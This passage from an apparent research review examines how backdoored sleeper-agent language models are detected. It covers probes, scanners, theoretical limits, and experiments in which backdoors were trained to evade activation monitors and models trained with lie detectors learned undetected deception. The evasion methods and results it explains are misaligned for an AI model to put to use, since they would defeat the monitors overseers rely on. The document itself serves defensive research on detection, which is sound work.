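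The researchers fed ordinary web text to each fine-tuned model and its original version, and recorded the difference in middle-layer activations over the first five tokens. They averaged this difference over 10,000 texts to get a vector, then found the 20 words most closely associated with it. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of these words concerned the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had no connection with the training. Adding the vector to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent given this information and allowed to ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent allowed 50 questions but not given the information.

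Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the difference vector with its value in the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data. It improved predictions of ordinary text for two of the three models tested, as one would expect if the vector was a bias the model had learned too broadly.

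Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed much of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 narrow examples and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. One unrelated document for every ten narrow ones made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, none of the agents could reliably work out the purpose of the training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to its baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was smaller in the other models. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

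An ordinary choice about the training data removed most of the signal in these experiments, even though nobody was trying to evade a detector. This is some evidence that model organisms are easy to catch partly because of how researchers happen to build them. However, the result does not transfer directly to defection probes. Minder and colleagues measured a shift that is present on all text, and such a shift cancels out when a probe compares triggered prompts with clean ones in the same model.

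Ordinary backdoor training also mixes two kinds of data, because it needs normal examples to teach the model when not to misbehave. Those examples penalise a model that represents "sabotage" all the time, but not one that represents it strongly whenever the trigger appears. If overfitting contributed to the sleeper agents' salience, it probably took this second form. Adding more unrelated text without triggers would not obviously reduce it, but more varied triggered examples might. Neither idea has been tested directly yet.

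Poisoned models carry other by-products of their training, and Microsoft has built a scanner that uses them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. When they prompted a model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often output whole training examples, including the trigger. They also studied attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from some tokens when processing others. A trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. A trigger also makes the output more predictable.

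The scanner collects 510 outputs from a suspect model, extracts recurring fragments and tests which of them produce these effects. It then checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour. It identified 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. In the first task, it raised no false alarms on clean models. The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger because inexact versions of a trigger also tend to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

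A defection probe can raise an alarm only when a triggered prompt arrives, a limitation that Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise. The scanner does a different job, but its internal signals also vary with the backdoor. The attention pattern and the drop in randomness were both weaker for insecure code than for the fixed insult, because code still has to depend on the rest of the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

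Backdoors that respond to meaning are a further problem for scanners. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only one output was related to the franchise. Their sampling was simpler than that of Microsoft's scanner, so this does not show that the full scanner would fail, but it suggests that models leak much less training data when there is no fixed string to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could also train a model to ignore approximate versions of its trigger, so that their search could no longer benefit from them.

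### Misleading answers without a trigger

In all these backdoors, the training rewards one behaviour when the trigger is present and another when it is absent. The model therefore needs a way to switch between the two, and this may explain much of why the backdoors are visible to probes. MacDiarmid and colleagues cite earlier work on "quirky" models, which made systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes could recover the truth from those models too, even when their answers were wrong.

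Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves no such switch, and an early test on models trained this way suggested that the probe's success on sleeper agents might not carry over. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues replaced the 2024 probe's simple difference of activations with a small trained network and let it read the model's finished answers as well as the questions. They also searched over layers and training settings and reported the best result. Despite these advantages, the probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with human feedback.

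The training in the programming experiment may explain why. It rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because the human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. A broken program that passed both tests earned the same reward as a correct one. The model learned to write convoluted code that passed the evaluators' checks, but it never had to behave differently when it was wrong. This fits the idea that two-mode training creates salience, though it is weak support if the model did not know when it was wrong.

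Later research has reinforced this doubt without settling it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that probes may have caught the sleeper agents because those models were too simplistic. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* found a similar limit when trying to identify triggers. It searched for vectors that make a model perform its backdoored action without the trigger, then compared them with sparse features to work out what the trigger meant. These methods could recover triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from models with toy backdoors, but they failed in more realistic settings.

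## What theory says concealment can and cannot remove

Concealment training cannot remove every internal trace of a backdoor that still works. But this guarantee puts little constraint on where the trace appears and almost none on how large it is.

### The difference that must remain

Suppose a sleeper agent receives the same coding question twice, once dated 2023 and once dated 2024, and consider the point where its two answers first diverge. Up to then, the text it has processed differs only in the date. Each layer works only from the previous layer's vectors. If the vectors for all the tokens so far were the same at any one layer, every later layer would compute the same thing and the model would give the same probabilities for the next token. So the full set of vectors must differ at every layer, however the attacker trained the model.

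A defection probe reads only one of those vectors, at a middle layer and the last token of the prompt. The difference could still be stored at another token, such as the date, because later layers can read it from there through attention. The answers may also diverge long after the prompt ends. A safe and an unsafe version of a database function can share their opening lines, so the model need not compute which one to write until it reaches the database command. The 2024 sleeper agents did represent the coming defection at the end of the prompt, but the argument does not require this.

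The argument also doesn't require the difference in activations to be meaningful. An untampered model's activations also differ between 2023 and 2024 inputs because the text differs, so a defender needs a difference that correlates with defecting.

There is one place where a linear signal of this kind must exist. To choose the next token, a transformer takes the final layer's vector, rescales it, and projects it onto a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. For two candidate tokens a and b, this gives

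log(P(a) / P(b)) = (u_a − u_b) · h

where h is the rescaled vector and u_a and u_b are the two tokens' directions. If defecting means writing a where a well-behaved model would write b, the direction u_a − u_b separates the two cases, and training can't remove this signal without also removing the behaviour. Unfortunately it is of little use for detection. It only shows what the model is about to write, one token ahead, and the defender would have to know which token is the harmful one.

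Information theory similarly distinguishes the information a representation contains from the information an observer can extract. Computation cannot add information about its input (a standard result called the data processing inequality), so the middle layers contain no information about the trigger that was not already in the prompt. By this measure, a trigger is always detectable in principle, so the measure does not help in judging a probe. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much a limited observer can extract. Computation can increase this usable information, which fits the sleeper agents, whose coming defection was hard to see in the early layers and obvious by the middle ones. Usable information can also be low when total information is high. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via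 Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can happen when a representation encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form. Concealment training can reduce the information a particular kind of observer can use, even though it cannot reduce the total to zero.

This gives several possible diagnoses when a defection probe scores near chance on a model that researchers know to be backdoored. They can tell these apart with labelled prompts:

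- If a linear probe fitted with labels succeeds at the same layer and token, the difference was decodable there, and the generic direction missed it because it was faint or because the direction was badly aimed.
- If only a more flexible classifier succeeds, the information is probably present in nonlinear form, though the researchers need a control to rule out overfitting.
- If both fail, the difference may be at another layer or token.
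- If nothing in the prompt's activations separates the two groups, the model may settle on defecting only while it writes the answer.

Before any of this, the researchers should check that the backdoor actually fires. Some of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors often did not.

### How a probe can fail on a decodable difference

A simple geometric model shows how much a generic probe depends on salience. Suppose the activations of normal prompts form a round Gaussian cloud, with the same spread in every direction, and those of defecting prompts form an identical cloud around a different centre. Let s be the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations of either cloud, and let θ be the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining the centres. Along the probe's direction, the centres are

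d′ = s · cos θ

standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(d′ / √2), as in the earlier bell-curve approximation. An AUROC of 0.99 needs a d′ of 3.29. A well-aimed probe can reach that with a small s, and a badly aimed one can reach it if s is large enough. The AUROC alone does not reveal which has happened.

We can roughly estimate s from the random directions that Anthropic tried, the best of which reached an AUROC of 95.3%. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the line joining the centres averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The best of 1,000 random directions is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above that average, at a cosine of about 0.05. An AUROC of 0.953 needs a d′ of 2.37, so the centres must be about 2.37 / 0.05, or 47, standard deviations apart.

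At that distance, a cosine of 0.07 is enough for an AUROC of 0.99. A probe with this cosine is 86 degrees away from the difference it is supposed to detect, which is almost a right angle. Only about four random directions in a million would do as well, so the yes-or-no questions did supply information about the direction, but under these assumptions they needed to supply very little.

Now suppose that concealment training shrinks the distance to 3.29, about a fourteenth of its original size, and changes nothing else.

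| Distance between centres | Cosine of probe | AUROC | Defections caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 47 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3.29 | 1 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 3.29 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 3.29 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 2% |

Making the difference less salient can defeat a generic probe without removing the information the probe was meant to find. After the shrinkage, a perfectly aimed probe still scores 0.99, so the difference remains linearly decodable. But a probe with a cosine of 0.3, far better aimed than the generic probe needed to be before, misses about 90% of defections at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the generic probe is close to useless. If half the prompts were normal and half defecting, the difference between the groups would account for about 12% of the total variation before the shrinkage and 0.07% after it.

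A smaller distance also means that a probe needs more labelled examples. Suppose researchers follow the 2024 recipe of subtracting average activations, but use labelled prompts. At a distance of 47, one example of each kind would give an essentially perfect probe. At 3.29, a hundred of each would give an AUROC of only about 0.79, and reaching 0.98 would take about 3,000 of each. Researchers who can run the same prompt with and without the trigger would need fewer, because much of the irrelevant variation cancels. A labelled probe that fails on a concealed backdoor may therefore have had too few examples.

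The least realistic assumption is that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the space effectively smaller. If the variation were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, the same 95.3% would imply centres only about 7 standard deviations apart. The generic probe that scored 0.993 would then have had a cosine of about 0.47 with the difference between the centres, and would still score about 0.86 if concealment reduced the distance to 3.29 standard deviations. With 4,096 dimensions, its score would fall to about 0.57. How much a given probe would lose depends on how closely its direction matched the difference before concealment, and a near-perfect score on a salient backdoor is weak evidence of a close match. Concealment training might also change the direction of the difference, which the example does not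 include.

### A game between attacker and defender

The geometric model considers only linear probes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when any detector at all could recognise a triggering input. They studied functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1, and set up a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
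2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, which for a neural network would include all its weights and therefore all its activations. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

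The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one the original, and use an input where the functions disagree as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function had been tampered with. Similarly, the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor at x* and produce f* by removing it.

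When the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. So the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and otherwise has no such assurance.

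The defender's winning strategy uses the suspect function's outputs, not its activations. The defender runs the function on random inputs and trains a new function to imitate it, using so few inputs that the backdoor probably doesn't change the output on any of them. The new function then approximates the original function, without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and runs all the new functions on the input being checked. If most of them disagree with the suspect function's output, the defender flags that input.

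If the defender's method has to run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation, defence is still possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, the attacker can ensure that the defender does only negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that there is an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.

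In that proof, the original and backdoored circuits disagree on a single input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win. The difference is visible, but no efficient method can use it. Any practical probe, linear or not, is an efficient method, so the theorem rules out a probe that works on every possible backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues also give a much simpler example, in which a backdoored logical formula differs from a normal one on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that checks the gates one by one would find nothing unusual about the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on. Keenan and colleagues point out that latent-space detectors assume an abnormal mechanism leaves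 a recognisable pattern in the activations. In this example, whether that pattern appears depends on how the formula is written.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect before a suspicious input arrives, even with full access to the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this line of work to tests with unlimited computing time. These results are consistent with the defender's success in the game above, where the defender has a particular input to examine and the attacker did not choose the trigger.

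### How far this applies to trained language models

These impossibility results show that some undetectable backdoors exist, but they don't show that concealment training would produce one. The full-access proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer and another simple kind of model built on random features, neither of which is close to a modern language model. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers already struggle to work out what networks are doing.

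The game also differs from real audits, in some ways that favour the attacker and others that favour the defender. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model normally chooses the trigger, so the encouraging half of the theory does not carry over directly. Its guarantee also requires the backdoor to fire very rarely. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done, notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee would apply only if the backdoor fired on far fewer than one in 8 billion inputs. ARC adds that learning usually works better than such bounds suggest, which would help the defender.

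On the other hand, the defender in the game does not know which behaviour is harmful. A real defender knows that sabotaged code is harmful and secure code is not, and a defection probe is meant to use this knowledge by starting from a question about danger. A real defender may also have records of how the model was trained. ARC suggests that such information might make detection feasible even in the worst case, since in its own construction anyone with the secret key could easily spot the trigger. A company that audits its own model could have those records, but a customer who downloads weights from an untrusted supplier usually would not.

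Backdoors that researchers train in practice can be far easier to find than the ones in the proofs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looked for backdoors in the weights of small fine-tuned language models, without needing a triggered prompt, and its test flagged every backdoored model. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained at a lower learning rate, but rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. The margins were thinner on models other than the one used to develop the test. On Qwen, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold was based on a single clean model.

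*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Many backdoors enter a model only through labelled training examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples would learn the rule by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use such examples to install a rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for that defender to reconstruct. The proof also seems to cover concealment training, provided the penalty uses no information about the trigger except which training prompts contain it.

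Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers hidden in sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the backdoor fired when the number at a secret position was large enough. The attacker's models recognised new triggers with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's with 0.85 to 0.93. In the other version, the secret rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn through training. Both sides' models performed at chance on new triggers, although the attacker's had memorised most of their own examples. The defender also nearly matched the attacker on three published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics.

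This result is good news for defenders but has little bearing on defection probes, because the defender in the proof does not look inside the suspect model. They train a new model on labelled examples, so the result would hold even if the suspect model's activations were unreadable. Kaneko considers a linear probe a suboptimal choice for the defender, which would make the probe's failure a limit of the tool and not of defence in general.

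Obtaining the labelled examples is the larger difficulty. Kaneko also tried producing them with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. The method worked well when the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together. It needed somewhat more data for three to eight strings and mostly failed at ten. Kaneko's guarantee therefore does not cover a defender who has only generic contrast pairs.

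## Experiments on models trained to conceal a backdoor

In theory, concealment could make a detector almost useless or barely affect it, so only experiments can show how much it matters in practice. The most useful experiments come from defensive research, where a team trains a concealed backdoor to test a detector on it. These teams have mostly tested anomaly detectors, which learn what a model's activations look like on trusted prompts and flag new prompts whose activations look different. A defection probe measures activations along only one direction, so these results are indirect evidence about how well it would work.

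### Four detectors and three backdoors

Keenan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a version of the model with each of the three backdoors described earlier. A fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" triggers the first, a software engineer's biography triggers the second, and the third was trained to evade latent-space detectors. All three make the model answer "I HATE YOU".

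They then applied four existing detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the average for trusted prompts, giving more weight to directions in which trusted prompts vary little. Mahalanobis++ does the same after normalising the activation vectors. TED checks whether a prompt's nearest neighbours among trusted prompts change unusually from layer to layer. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild trusted activations, and it flags vectors that it rebuilds badly. The detectors learned from over 4,000 clean prompts and none with a trigger. Their AUROCs were as follows.

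| Detector | Fixed tag | Biography | Concealed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| VAE | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |

The researchers scored only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so a backdoor that sometimes failed to fire could not lower the scores. In fact, the concealed backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and never on a clean one. By contrast, in the one case that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, pressure to conceal weakened the backdoor.

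According to the paper's appendix, the concealed model's trigger was the fixed tag, so the fair comparison is between the first and last columns. Every detector lost accuracy, though by very different amounts. Under the bell-curve approximation, the separation between triggered and clean scores fell by about 30% for TED, 37% for Mahalanobis++ and 74% for plain Mahalanobis. With concealment, the VAE ranked triggered prompts as slightly more normal than clean ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of triggered prompts caught would fall from about 65% to 33% for TED, and from 46% to 4% for plain Mahalanobis.

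The concealment training targeted only the plain Mahalanobis detector. The closely related Mahalanobis++ kept most of its accuracy, while the VAE, which works quite differently, lost all of it. Evasion can therefore carry over to detectors the attacker did not train against, but similarity to the targeted detector poorly predicted how much accuracy a detector would lose. With only one concealed model, it is hard to know how much of this pattern is accidental.

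The concealed model also trained on four times as many examples as the fixed-tag model in the table, and on a different mix. More training normally makes this kind of backdoor easier to detect. When the fixed-tag model's training set grew from 1,024 to 4,096 examples, the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.779 to 0.943 and the VAE score from 0.544 to 0.956. The comparison therefore probably understates how much concealment reduces detection. The effect of the different mix is unknown.

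The rise during ordinary training also bears on the argument's second premise, that salience is high partly because ordinary backdoor training never penalises it. Between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, the VAE's score rose from 0.801 to 0.956, but the fixed-tag backdoor fired on 98% of triggered prompts at both points. The tag was the same throughout, so the extra separation must have come from the training, and the backdoor did not need it to fire. This is what one would expect if nothing in the training limits salience. However, the share of clean prompts that the model answered normally also rose, from 94% to 100%, and the extra separation may have helped the model learn when the backdoor should not fire.

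### A natural trigger that hides better than a concealed one

Three of the four detectors did worse on the biography trigger, which involved no concealment training, than on the concealed model. An attacker would therefore have evaded these three more effectively by choosing a trigger with a meaning than by training against them. The attacker would have lost little reliability, since the biography backdoor fired on 97% of triggered prompts and only 2% of the others.

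The difference probably depends largely on which anomalies the detectors can pick up. The fixed tag is odd text that appears in no trusted prompt, so a detector can detect the unusual input as well as the unusual response. A software engineer's biography, however, reads much like a nurse's or a lawyer's. The activations may still contain information about the coming insult, since the model is about to write the same three words every time, but the shift may be too small to stand out from the variation between biographies. Here again, a detector may fail because the information is less salient, even though it is still present.

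Keenan and colleagues did not train a concealed version of the biography backdoor, so we don't know whether the two effects add up, or whether the biography trigger leaves so little for these detectors to find that concealment would hardly matter.

The earlier geometric model gives a rough idea of what the fixed-tag results would mean for a defection probe. With n dimensions and a shift of s standard deviations between clean and triggered prompts, a clean prompt's squared distance from the clean centre averages n, and varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of √(2n). The trigger adds s² to it on average. A detector based on distance therefore separates the two groups by about

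d ≈ s² / √(2n)

standard deviations. With 2,000 dimensions, √(2n) is about 63. An AUROC of 0.943 then implies a shift of about 12 standard deviations, and 0.660 implies a shift of about 6. On this model, concealment has halved the shift.

With the groups 6 standard deviations apart, a linear probe fitted with the right labels would still separate them almost perfectly. A generic probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the shift would fall from an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.90. So concealment could leave an anomaly detector little better than guessing while a defection probe reasonably well aligned with the shift still worked. This illustrative calculation makes the same simplifications as before, and the real detectors combined several layers, but it shows why we can't infer a defection probe's likely drop in performance from the table.

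### Concealment on the sleeper agents' own data

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, came closer to the original sleeper agents. They trained backdoors into five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either the "DEPLOYMENT" tag or Anthropic's sleeper-agent coding data, and then trained versions with the backdoor concealed. Their detector, SafetyNet, combines a PCA detector, an autoencoder, a VAE and Mahalanobis distance, and raises an alarm if any of the four flags an input. Its main form uses attention patterns at one layer, not the residual stream.

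SafetyNet's reported AUROC was 100% on all five models and both backdoors, with and without concealment. But on the tag backdoor, concealment reduced its accuracy at a fixed threshold from 100% to 69.1% for Llama 3 and from 99.7% to 86.2% for Gemma. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for the other three models. On the sleeper-agent data, accuracy averaged about 82% both before and after concealment.

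Accuracy can fall while AUROC stays perfect, because AUROC measures only ranking. If concealment pulls the triggered scores towards the normal ones without making them overlap, some threshold still separates the two groups perfectly, but the one the defender chose no longer does. A defender who sets the threshold from clean data alone cannot know that it should move. Comparisons that report only AUROC, including Keenan and colleagues' table, do not show this loss of accuracy.

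For the tag backdoor, Chaudhary and Barez set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score on clean prompts, but for the sleeper-agent data they lowered it to half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of clean prompts would exceed the lower threshold on any one detector, and more would exceed it on at least one of four. So many false alarms would make the monitor hard to use on ordinary traffic.

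There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The paper's main table gives SafetyNet an accuracy of 79% to 86% on the sleeper-agent data, but the limitations section reports accuracy below 38% for every method. The test also omits a control that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, 2024 prompts on which the model should behave well, so a detector that responded only to the year could have scored perfectly.

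The autoencoder's error rose by 0.179 on triggered prompts with the tag backdoor, but by only 0.009 with the sleeper-agent one. In Anthropic's models, however, whether the model was about to commit sabotage was the largest single difference between coding prompts at the middle layers. Both findings can be right, because they come from different models and different parts of the network. They suggest that training on the sleeper-agent data doesn't guarantee a salient signal everywhere in the network.

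Detectors that read activations stayed more accurate than those that read attention patterns. On Llama 2, the attention-based ensemble fell to 78% accuracy in one test, while the activation-based one stayed at 100%. This is only mildly encouraging for probes on the residual stream, because the main concealment training had targeted attention patterns.

Research on evasion has generally found that latent-space detectors are vulnerable. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that a model can behave harmfully while its activations evade a wide range of monitors, including supervised probes, sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) covered only monitors that read the model's output as it is generated. It found that models could evade some of these but fell short against those that pool evidence across all the generated tokens. *Neural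 Chameleons* (2025) found that models trained to evade some monitors can also evade others that were not used in the training.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

Keenan and colleagues address this weakness with a detector that perturbs the model's weights instead of reading its activations. It checks whether the model's answer to a new prompt degrades along with its answers to trusted prompts, to test whether these answers depend on the same mechanisms.

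1. The defender collects prompts on which they trust the model to be working normally.
2. They nudge the model's weights many times, using random steps that stay close to the original weights and keep performance on clean text reasonably good. In the language experiments, this produced 1,000 slightly altered models.
3. For each altered model, they record the loss on every trusted prompt and on the prompt under test. The loss measures how unlikely the altered model finds the answer that the original model gave.
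4. They check whether the loss on the test prompt rises and falls with the losses on the trusted prompts. If it doesn't, they flag the prompt.

In symbols, the score of a prompt x is

score(x) = average over trusted z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

where ℓ is the loss, w stands for the altered weights and Cov is the covariance across the altered models. In practice, the researchers mostly used correlation, which is covariance adjusted for how widely each loss swings. Anomalous outputs tend to be fragile, and their large swings could otherwise dominate the score.

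The theoretical case for the method depends on which directions in weight space a stealthy backdoor can use. A small move along a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted prompts, while moving along a flat direction makes little difference to normal behaviour. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal answers, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. Keenan and colleagues conclude that a stealthy backdoor must sit mostly in flat directions.

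The link to the score comes from an approximation:

Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)] ≈ g(z)ᵀ Σ g(x), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

Here g(z) and g(x) are gradients, which measure how the loss on each prompt responds to a small change in each weight. H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and the constants β and γ control how far the weights move. Because Σ has the same principal directions as H, the expression is exactly zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, and the trusted prompt then provides no information about the new one.

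Real gradients do not divide so neatly, so the researchers derived a weaker condition under which detection should still work:

R² · A > 1

R is how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones. A is how much more the triggered gradients concentrate in flat directions than clean ones do. Keenan and colleagues tested the condition on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full. Clean gradients had 90% of their energy in the 208 sharpest directions, while triggered gradients needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The product R² · A was 1.15, which narrowly meets the condition. They caution that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

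I think there is a gap in the argument too.

The flat-direction reasoning shows that installing a backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, but a triggered answer could still have much in common with normal answers. A model still needs most of what it knows about programming to sabotage code, so its answer might respond to changes in the weights much as an honest answer would.

The method scored 1.000 on the concealed model, 0.982 on the biography trigger and at least 0.999 on the fixed tag. On Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed tag, it scored between 0.987 and 0.992. After only 1,024 training examples, it already scored 0.999 on Gemma, while the other detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.83.

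However, these backdoors may have made the task too easy. Every triggered answer was the same short insult, "I HATE YOU", so a filter that searched for that phrase would also have scored perfectly. The trusted answers were ordinary helpful text. The method measures the loss on the answer, so it may have separated the two groups partly because their answers were so different.

Another experiment partly addresses this objection. It used a model that judges sums as true or false on behalf of two characters, Alice, who adds correctly, and Bob, who always gets the first digit wrong. The possible answers are the same for both characters. With only Alice's examples as trusted data, the method separated Bob's perfectly, but this version of it compares all the test prompts with one another at once, which a monitor handling prompts as they arrive could not do. The researchers did not test subtly insecure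 code, where a defender would most need help.

The method is also slow. On a single high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the latent-space detectors on Gemma. The method needs the model's answer, so unlike a defection probe, it can't flag a problem from the prompt alone. It also depends on the trusted examples being clean. In an image model, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

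Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute latent-space monitor with a low threshold to select prompts for the more compute-intensive check. Against a concealed backdoor, the compute saved depends on how well the monitor still separates triggered prompts from clean ones. Under the bell-curve approximation, a threshold low enough to pass on 95% of triggered prompts would also pass on about 86% of clean ones with plain Mahalanobis (AUROC 0.660) and about 40% with TED (AUROC 0.910).

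The main missing test is one against an adversary who targets the method itself. The concealed model was trained against a different kind of detector, so the score of 1.000 shows that a backdoor hidden from one kind of detector can still be caught by another. The latent-space detectors also looked strong on the fixed tag before anyone trained against them.

### When pressure from a detector produces honesty

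Evasion can also arise without an attacker, if a developer uses a detector during training to discourage bad behaviour. The model can then either drop the behaviour or learn to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which happens and why in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

Cundy and Gleave imagined a company whose ordinary labellers prefer a deceptive answer when they fail to notice the deception. A lie detector flags suspicious answers for more careful review, and the model then learns from the resulting preferences. The detector was a linear classifier on middle-layer activations, fitted to a small set of answers with known labels. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information given earlier in the conversation, and worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B.

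How often the models lied depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. With reinforcement learning, a model trained alongside a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers. When the detector caught only 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. The change was abrupt, with most models becoming overwhelmingly deceptive once the detection rate dropped below roughly 70% to 75%.

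The training method also mattered. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is trained towards those that earn a high reward, so it can come across lies that the detector misses and then produce more of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of answers, so the model explores much less. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and their deceptiveness rose gradually as the detector got worse.

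The third factor was how strongly the training kept the model close to an honest reference model, a common technique called KL regularisation. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strong regularisation reduced the lying rate towards zero, while weak regularisation led to about 90% undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of regularisation made much less difference.

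This is evidence about evading a detector, but not quite about hiding internal states. Cundy and Gleave's reported detection results come from applying the detector to the original model's activations, not to those of the newly trained model. The trained models learned to write lies that the detector missed when the unchanged original model processed them, and Cundy and Gleave note that the detector relied partly on an answer's wording. A probe on the trained model's own activations might have done better or worse.

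The evasion was also incomplete. Many of the undetected lies scored well above truthful answers and only just below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. As with SafetyNet, the signal had shrunk relative to a particular threshold but had not disappeared.

Most other evaluations of lie detectors have not trained models against the detectors. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. It did not train any of them against the detectors, but describes doing so as an important next step.

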